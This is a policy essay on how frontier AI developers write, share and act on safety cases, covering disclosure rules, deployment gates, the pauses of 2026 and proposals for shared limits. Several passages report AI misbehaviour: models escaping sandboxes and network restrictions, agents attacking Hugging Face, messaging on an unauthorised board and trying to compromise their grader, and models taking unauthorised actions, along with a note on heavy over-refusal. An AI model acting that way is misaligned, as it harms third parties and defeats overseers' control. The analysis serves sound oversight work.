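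A reviewer can also describe what a company cut from a report without revealing the content. Lucas Sato of METR did this on LessWrong for METR's report on an OpenAI model. The cuts included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered it reasonable for a company to check a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The same terms would be unsuitable for a review that a deployment decision depends on, because the company could then edit the conclusions about its own product.

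#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a major model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff also document the results of the risk assessment in a Model Report. The company says it records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The record therefore contains two parts of a safety case, the argument and some of the conditions that define its scope. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or elsewhere, but it does not promise to publish the justification.

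Google DeepMind publishes model cards and, for some recent models, a separate report on how it applied its Frontier Safety Framework. It has not promised to publish the safety cases that its governance body reviews, and it has been late with simpler documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as experimental in March 2025 but did not publish the first model card until April. The experimental label did little for users, since it did not change the model's risks.

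### What governments receive before release

AI developers have mostly given the British and American governments models to test rather than safety arguments to review. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It said it would also work closely with its British counterpart, AISI, to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October, and published the results in November.

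Tests like these happen early enough to influence a release, and government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company does not. But a tester who has the model but not the safety case has to guess which results the developer is relying on. If the developer's whole argument is that its filters stop novices from getting help with a weapon, testers who don't know this may spend their two weeks measuring how well the unfiltered model writes code.

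Anthropic has partly closed this gap. In September 2025 it said it had given both institutes prototypes of its safeguards to attack, explained how the safeguards worked, and shared their known vulnerabilities and internal reports on them. This is a large part of the evidence for a safeguards case, and the institutes had some of it before Anthropic put the safeguards into use. The public cannot tell whether the institutes raised objections that Anthropic rejected, because they do not routinely publish their advice.

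Google DeepMind makes a narrower promise. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities. A government would hear about the most dangerous cases, but only after Google had decided that its own safeguards were inadequate. The Seoul commitments are broader. Signatories agreed to share what they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves the timing and content to each company.

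### What the law requires

Since 2025, some of this sharing has been compulsory. None of the duties below requires developers to submit a safety case, although the European one comes close.

| Duty | Who receives what | When | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office receives the Model Report; the public may receive a summary | By the time the model goes on the market | Review before release |
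| California's SB 53 | Public receives summaries of risk assessments; a state office receives summaries about internal use | At or before release; every three months for internal use, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | An argument that the risk is acceptable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework and reports, on a similar model to California's | From January 2027 | An argument that the risk is acceptable |
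| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors examine the developer | From 2028 | Depends on what the auditors must judge |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show they have done this. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

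A company that signs the Code promises to write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin the company applied, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and include any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, without redactions unless national security law requires redactions.

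A well-written Model Report could serve as a safety case. The Code does not guarantee this, because a company judges the risk against tiers it defined itself and need not defend its choice of tiers as carefully as Buhl and colleagues would ask. The timing is a more serious problem. A company can submit the report as late as launch day, and if it is acting in good faith, it can send its main reasons first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the report can inform an investigation or a demand for changes but will rarely affect the decision to release.

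Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. METR's example framework likewise provides a full report to the AI Office and summaries to everyone else.

Developers also have to keep the report current. OpenAI says that it will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, and that it will consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months. It will skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids unnecessary work if the new model is released on time, but if the release is delayed, the old model remains available with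 a justification that has not been updated.

#### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a company to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. In the report, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by stating that it ran certain tests and that the model stayed below a threshold, without explaining why a model below that threshold is safe enough.

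The Californian law goes further than the EU Code in one respect. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including those not released to the public. The law does not give the state power to stop that use.

SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the redacted and full versions after an accident, which gives companies a reason not to conceal a weakness by claiming it is a trade secret.

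The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This should make companies more careful about what they claim, but a developer that publishes a full safety case exposes many more statements to challenge than a rival that publishes a few test scores. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by requiring every developer to publish a full safety case. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a leading developer by itself, though an official finding that the developer had misled the public might do more damage.

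New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been close to a legal duty to make a safety case. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law closer to California's, which relies on disclosure. But New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

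Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors must check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can catch missed tests and broken promises, but not a framework that allows too much risk. Anthropic has already promised to commission a review about once a year that, under its policy, will cover procedural compliance and not substantive outcomes. If Illinois requires no more than that, the law will mainly extend the practice to companies that have not adopted it. To test a safety case, an auditor would need the authority to reject its conclusion even if the procedure was sound.

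These state laws may not last in their present form. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have replaced a significant part of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival federal proposal, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic's critics also object that the draft would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. A single national rule could improve on the state laws if it required companies to submit their full argument before release, but it would be worse if it only replaced several disclosure duties with one.

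Developers could share their safety cases without waiting for legislation. A developer that has signed the EU Code already writes a justification for each covered model and lists the conditions that would undermine it. With little new writing, it could send the same text to the British and American institutes a month before launch and, on the day of release, publish a version that marks every omission. This would give an outside body time to object before the launch, but none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has promised in its framework to do that for every major model.

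## Letting the safety case decide whether a model is deployed

If an outside institute received a safety case a month before launch, it could object in time, but the developer would still decide whether to change its plans in response. A developer acts on a safety case only if it would have decided differently had the case failed, however thorough the case and its review were.

Outsiders see a single decision, usually after a safety case has passed, and cannot observe what the company would have done if the result had been different. They have to look for indirect signs, such as whether the reviewers finished before managers decided and whether the company had written down what would follow from a failure. The best sign is a failed case that kept a model off the market. If every case passes, the company's models may all be safe, or its reviewers may approve everything. The company could help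 outsiders tell which by disclosing how many drafts its reviewers sent back and why.

### Gates, inputs and records

A developer can require reviewers to accept a safety case before anyone may deploy the model. It can instead use the case as one input, which leaders weigh against other considerations such as the model's benefits. Or staff can write the case after the company has decided, as a record of the decision.

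Suppose reviewers reject a safety case a week before launch because the red team had too little time. If the case is a gate, the company postpones the launch until the red team has finished. If it is one input to the decision, the chief executive may still launch on schedule because she thinks the remaining risk is small. If it is only a record, the launch goes ahead anyway and staff reword the document.

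A safety case used as a gate meets the definition only if reviewers are free to reject it. One used as an input sometimes meets it, such as when the case persuades a leader who had planned to launch not to. One used only as a record never meets it, though it may help an investigator after an accident.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both word their rules as gates. Google DeepMind's rule applies to models at a Critical Capability Level, and OpenAI's bars deployment of a model with High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the people responsible for the launch also judge whether the model has met the condition. That makes OpenAI's reports closer to an input to the decision than a gate.

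Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy as replacing a rule that could prevent a release with one that documents it. This is a little harsh. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must still judge each Risk Report's assessment adequate, so a report on an unreleased model is an input to the deployment decision, although a report on models that customers have used for months is mostly a record.

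### What can follow from a review

A developer has more choices than releasing a model or refusing to. The right one depends on which part of the safety case failed.

| What the reviewers find | Matching decision |
|---|---|
| Every claim holds for the planned use | Release |
| The claims hold only for some users or tasks | Limited release |
| A safeguard is too weak to support its claim | More safeguards, then another review |
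| Evidence is missing or inconclusive | Delay |
| The model behaves badly and no safeguard makes up for it | Cancellation |
| A defeater appears after release | More safeguards, restricted access or withdrawal |

A limited release changes the scope, so the developer has to argue for the narrower use separately. Anthropic combined several of these outcomes for Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. It planned a release for February 2026 but delayed wide access by four months to strengthen its protections, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, 2026). In June the company sold one underlying model as two products. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards that route questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, while selected customers got Mythos 5. A spokesperson told Semafor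 that the two differed only in "what our safeguards will allow" (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*).

A safety case for Fable has to show that the safeguards hold against the whole public, while a case for Mythos can rely on who the customers are and what they have agreed to. Amodei has also warned that another developer could train its own model on the answers of Anthropic's model, a technique called distillation, and reproduce the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Neither safety case would address this danger if it covered only direct use.

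A delay can be an ineffective response if the company does not decide beforehand what will end it. Managers who are waiting for "more confidence" can decide they have enough of it as soon as a rival launches something. If the reviewers found that the red team had covered only half of the harmful requests, for example, the company could delay the launch until the red team has tested the other half.

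### OpenAI's review before each stage

In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, staff train, test and use models inside sandboxes without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. A safety case for this stage could therefore rest on the argument that the model cannot reach anything it could damage, even if it behaves badly.

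That argument no longer holds once employees start using the model for practical work. They can then give it access to the wider internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's report on the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. External deployment adds people the company does not employ and cannot discipline, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

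At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Including access makes sense because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. For example, a model that is safe enough in a sandbox needs a new safety argument before staff connect it to their email.

OpenAI has also built a way to enforce a refusal. IT之家 reports that its "Control Room" can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, and that individual teams do not have to build their own controls because this one is part of the infrastructure that runs the models. OpenAI allows up to an hour for raising and checking an alert, so detecting and assessing the problem takes up most of the time needed to stop a misbehaving model.

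The general description leaves several questions open:

- **Does every review examine a safety case?** OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes and makes safety reviews a requirement, but it does not connect the two. A model might pass a review without a written argument.
- **Who decides?** OpenAI writes of "our determinations", which the Safety Advisory Group "may" review and a board committee oversees. Its training guidelines are clearer, since they let each of several senior managers veto a run.
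- **What counts as sufficient?** The word has no further definition, so two reviewers could apply quite different standards to the same model.
- **Can a model go back a stage?** A model that misbehaves in internal use might have to return to the sandbox, with a new case before it leaves again.

OpenAI may answer some of these questions when it finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* says much of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI could settle the most important question with a short addition that lists the people who must accept the safety case at each stage and lets any of them stop the model.

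### What drove the decisions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training at least eight times in 2026. Their stated reasons were test results, incidents or their own judgement of the risk. Staff may have written safety cases in some instances, but the companies did not cite any in their public explanations.

| Decision | Outcome | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Delay, then limited release | Judgement that safeguards against misuse were too weak |
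| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model, by July | Withdrawal, then limited use | Failures during use |
| OpenAI pauses work on Astra in August and restricts its cyber abilities in September | More safeguards, then limited release | Capability tests |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks, August | Delay | An incident and Astra's test results |
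| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks, summer | Delay | Incidents |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, September | Delay | An incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancellation | Alignment tests |
| Anthropic puts off early training of its next model from November to January | Delay | Decision to raise its own standards |

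#### Test results

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to letting a safety case decide deployment. OpenAI wrote its rule on Critical capabilities in April 2025, long before it knew which model would first reach them. When tests in August 2026 indicated that Astra might have, the company paused internal work on the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to systems that met a stricter security standard. At release, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Lower test scores would presumably have meant no pause and a wider release, so the tests did affect the decision. But the public has not seen the argument that the stricter controls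 were good enough for work to resume.

Even this example is less clear because the tests came a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had other reasons to tighten security. The company says its measures were not solely a response to the breach, and nobody outside it can tell how much the tests and the breach each contributed.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. On CNBC, Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model to meet safety standards. Both explanations can be true, but if the model was a poor product as well as a risky one, OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop it, and the decision is weak evidence of how the company would treat an unsafe model that customers wanted. OpenAI also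 gave up fairly little by skipping a version, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hopes to train further models from the same base.

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases the same week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they could not have required a safety case for the model's release.

#### Incidents

In September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Such an incident is a defeater for the claim that the sandbox contains the model. With a written case for each training run, staff could have immediately looked up which other runs depended on that claim, and managers would have known which claim to re-establish before restarting. Outsiders can't tell from the length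 of the pause what evidence ended it.

Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had its pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its previous work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). These criteria resemble a gate, but a team can finish its list of repairs without anyone having argued that the next training run is safe.

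These pauses were responsible, but a safety case should let a developer stop earlier. A company that pauses only after an incident learns from the damage what a reviewer might have found in the safety case's argument. The incidents of 2026 were mild enough for the companies to recover and learn from them, but it isn't safe to assume that later ones will be.

#### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, is unusual because no incident prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters, and it says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays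 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Raising the standard first and then waiting to meet it is the right order. But "satisfied" is Anthropic's own judgement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date or any record they could use to check the new one. The essay also gives some evidence in the company's favour. A stock market prospectus filed on 26 October disclosed that Anthropic had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic had also decided on the delay at least five weeks before announcing it as a safety measure.

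Anthropic has set a clearer condition for ending its hold on the general release of some newer models, which is that its misuse classifiers improve. Despite the hold, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) comments that the company has yet to show how its call for a slower pace changes its products, whether through longer evaluations, restricted abilities or later releases. A safety case for each release could show this by stating what Anthropic had waited for.

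### Deciding again after release

Some assumptions behind a decision to deploy hold only for a limited time, such as Buhl and colleagues' allowance for a year of better prompting and scaffolding. Others fail without warning, as when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. A developer that used a safety case to decide on deployment has to be willing to change that decision after launch if the case no longer holds.

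Before July 2026, OpenAI paused and restored internal access to a model in roughly the way a safety case would have required, though it had not published one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited number of people inside it use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access when they saw new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. Staff turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing. Having repaired the argument for deployment, OpenAI made a new decision to restore limited access, with a narrower scope.

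#### What should trigger a review

Some triggers for a review are easy to set in advance. A review can start automatically on a set date, after a fixed amount of further training, or when there is a change in who may use the model or what it may access, such as a new tool.

Events are harder, and the important ones may happen at another company. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nine days later, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. A developer could require itself to do such a review by treating a serious incident at any frontier company as a defeater for every safety case that relies on a similar safeguard.

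OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that its risk assessment "may" continue after deployment and can draw on monitoring, experience with other models and investigations of serious incidents. These are the right sources, but no one could tell whether OpenAI had missed a reassessment unless it replaced "may" with a list of events that require one and a deadline for each.

#### Cases that staff update continuously

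Revising a long safety case by hand is slow, and engineers in most industries rarely have to do it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated system based on methods from self-driving cars. Developers write the argument in a form that software can check, and they attach measurable indicators to its claims. When an indicator passes a set limit, the system helps staff find and revise the affected claims. The paper demonstrates the approach on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber abilities.

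Suppose a safety case assumes that monitors catch 95 percent of misbehaviour, and staff plant 100 examples a week to check, expecting five misses. If they set the alarm at ten misses, monitors that still work as assumed will set it off in about 3 percent of weeks, or about once every eight months. If the catch rate has fallen to 85 percent, the alarm will go off in about 94 percent of weeks. A lower limit would catch smaller declines but produce more false alarms, which staff might learn to ignore.

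Indicators track only claims that have already been written down. They would not have caught the failures of OpenAI's long-running model, because nobody had thought to test for those failures. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the initial argument right matters most, especially for the most severe risks. A developer would therefore need a way for people who use the model to report behaviour that no indicator covers, and someone with the authority to suspend the safety case based on such a report.

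The developer should also decide beforehand what happens to the model while staff revise the case. If the model stays fully available, critics have to prove that it is dangerous before anything changes. Restricting it to uses that the case's remaining claims support would keep the burden of proof on the developer. This would be costly for a popular product, so the company would have a reason to keep the case sound.

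#### Withdrawing a model

In October 2026 a British parliamentary committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if a security agency or AISI warned them about a dangerous model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports their answers. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would check the warning at once, as a matter of the highest priority. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could halt deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, went further, saying the company would withdraw the model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

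Both answers put the burden of proof on the government. Under a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so an agency would only need to refute one step of the argument, for example by showing that a safeguard fails against a method foreign hackers already use. The developer would then have to fix that step or restrict the model. Under Anthropic's answer, the agency would have to show that the model is dangerous, which is much harder for people who did not build it.

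Both representatives also pointed out that their companies do not always control models that others host. Clymer and colleagues' example requires the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, which a developer cannot truthfully claim it can do for a copy it is unable to switch off on another company's servers. The developer could solve this problem by adding a duty to suspend the model to its hosting contracts and testing whether hosts can do so in time. No contract would help with a model whose weights anyone can download, so the safety case would have to hold even though the model could not be withdrawn.

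### The cost of holding back alone

The most serious objection to acting on a safety case is that if a careful company holds back alone, it loses ground to less careful ones, and the world may be no safer. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei (2026) likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute.

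#### When the objection holds

Whether holding back helps depends on where the harm goes. Let h be the yearly harm to expect from the careful company's model, g the harm from a rival's model if the same people used it instead, and s the share of use that would move to the rival. If the company withholds its model, it reduces total harm when

h > s × g

If the rival's model is three times as dangerous, withholding the careful company's model increases the overall danger once more than a third of its use moves to the rival. For misuse, the relevant users are attackers, who may switch more readily than ordinary customers. The objection is therefore strong when a comparable model with weak safeguards is already on sale.

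The argument that customers would switch to a rival is much weaker when the danger is that a model acts against its own developer, because that harm does not move with the customers. A company that doesn't train or use such a model removes the risk its own model would have created, and the risk from the rival's model stays the same unless the extra revenue lets the rival develop models faster.

The failed case also weakens the objection. A company that relies on the objection has to believe that its own model is safer than the alternative, but it could not show how dangerous its model is. Even if it knows that its safeguards are better than a rival's, it may be wrong about what the model would do.

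In Amodei's longer-term version, Anthropic wants to lead so that others copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He says this works best for the company in front, but concedes that it also works to some extent from behind and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if AI can no longer be built safely, but doesn't explain how he would find out. A safety case that the company had agreed to act on would be one way to find out.

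#### How much a delay costs

Evidence on how much delays hurt developers is mixed. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and funds that track the index had to buy it.

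A delay can also shrink a company's lead while doing little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates from a model of AI progress that the six-week delay pushes back their arrival by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research on future ones would have a larger effect. If the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

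These estimates count against delay as a way to slow the field. They matter less when a developer delays because a safety case failed, since the purpose is then to fix the argument about a single model. A six-week delay would be worthwhile if staff reassigned to security and monitoring could then support a claim that they couldn't before.

#### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written the objection into their policies. OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That makes the clause easier to reconcile with letting the safety case decide deployment than Anthropic's two promises to delay, which do not apply when Anthropic merely lacks evidence about its rivals.

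A company could use either clause without distorting its safety case by separating the finding on safety from the decision to deploy. Its reviewers would record that the case had failed and which claim they rejected. The leadership would then announce that it was releasing the model anyway, identify the rival product it thought justified this, and explain why a limited release would not be enough. The public would see how often the company relied on the exception. Without that separation, the company is likely to cite the rival's behaviour in the safety case as a reason to call the same risk acceptable.

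### Shared limits

If one company cannot hold back alone, the obvious solution is for all of them to hold back together. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. A day later, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, OpenAI was calling for international standards that would help solve collective action problems and define what counts as high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

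OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, went further. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This second requirement amounts to requiring a safety case from every developer, and it would apply before a company built the next system as well as before it sold one. OpenAI argues that shared standards would protect more cautious companies from falling behind. It adds that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

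#### Measuring the thresholds

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it exactly, without deciding which dangerous tasks to test.

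Perplexity depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so two companies can get different numbers from equally good models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Infocom also reports that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The omission of such improvements is serious because a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model far better at long tasks while barely changing its perplexity, and OpenAI's pauses this year concerned that kind of training. A shared threshold would have to rely on the other evaluations that OpenAI mentions at least as much as on perplexity.

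OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitorability is a workable subject for a safety case because reviewers could plant misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch. The developer would have to argue that the planted misbehaviour resembles what a capable model would try.

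#### Who would enforce them

OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI also acknowledges that interpreting the standards will require judgement, so a careless company could still write a weak demonstration and declare that it had met the standard. Rivals would hold back together only if the same body judged all of their cases or could at least reject any of them.

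Companies may not be free to arrange this among themselves. Amodei has said that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Agreements between rivals to delay products are suspect under competition law, even when their purpose is safety. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic quietly hold back its own strongest models for a while in return, without a public commitment because of legal concerns. But rivals cannot rely on each other's restraint without a commitment. A law would remove both this problem and the legal risk.

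Amodei's own proposal, published on the same day as OpenAI's, is for such a law. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, government agencies or organisations they license would test it, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. A company could therefore not waive the assessment. Mowshowitz supports the requirement for independent audits but doubts that it would have "teeth". He finds it hard to see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company could not manipulate. Letting the regulator reject unconvincing cases would partly address this, because a company would then gain little from a report that was complete but unconvincing.

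Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, and he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. But to slow the field, he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, and his organisation has published a post arguing against using safety cases to set the pace of development for now. A regulator could check a cap by counting chips, but to check a safety case it would have to argue with the company's experts about whether the case was sound.

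A cap is easier to enforce, but a company could stay under it and still deploy a dangerous model. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Companies would still have to decide which models to deploy during those years.

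## Sharing lessons between developers

Buhl and colleagues' last recommendation is that developers take part in industry-wide work on methods and good practice. While a shared safety case helps its readers judge one model, shared lessons help other developers write or review better cases for different models.

A lesson can be a method, a template, an argument that failed, the findings of an incident investigation, or a near miss (an event that could have done serious harm but did not). Lessons usually contain less sensitive material than a safety case. For example, any company planning a staff survey can avoid the flaws that METR found in Anthropic's, and sharing those flaws reveals nothing about Claude.

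Developers can learn the most from each other's failures, but failures are also what they are least likely to share. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei explains how good practices spread between companies. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. But recruits can pass on only what Anthropic is known for, and companies don't advertise safety arguments that failed review.

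### What has passed through the existing channels

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its reports explain how members test for dangerous abilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and work with outside assessors. A developer starting from nothing can learn a lot from these reports, but they describe practice in general terms and include little about which arguments reviewers have rejected.

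In March 2025 the Forum's members, by then including Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to exchange confidential information about safeguard flaws, attackers, and worrying new model abilities. This information is closer to what safety case writers need, because a jailbreak that works at one company may be a defeater for a safeguards case at another. Outsiders cannot tell how often members have revised their safeguards because of a rival's warning.

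AISI has published the material that developers can use most directly, including the cyber template it helped to write. Hilton and colleagues at AISI set out open research questions about how to write safety cases and put them into practice. In 2025 AISI researchers sketched a safety case for a model trained through debate, in which copies of the model argue against each other before a judge. The case rests on four claims: the model has become good at debate, a good debater is mostly honest, the model will not become much less honest after release, and its users can tolerate some errors. The researchers also listed the problems to be solved before the argument is convincing, so a developer that borrows the structure knows which steps still lack support. But AISI writes about hypothetical systems, so its templates cannot show how an argument holds up when a company is working to a launch date.

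OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. Neither company presented the results as a strict comparison.

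Such an exchange can strengthen a safety case because a developer is less likely to have trained its model, even by accident, to pass a test that a rival wrote. If a model passes its developer's tests but fails the rival's, the developer learns that its own tests may have missed a problem. However, the 2025 exercise came too late to affect any release, and the companies exchanged test results rather than arguments. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release. This would fix the timing, but each company would have to show a rival an unfinished product.

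#### After the attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026 OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published reports on the July attack. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises the main facts. About 1,200 agents, roughly 95 percent of them running an internal research model, escaped their sandbox during a test. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to compromise the system grading them.

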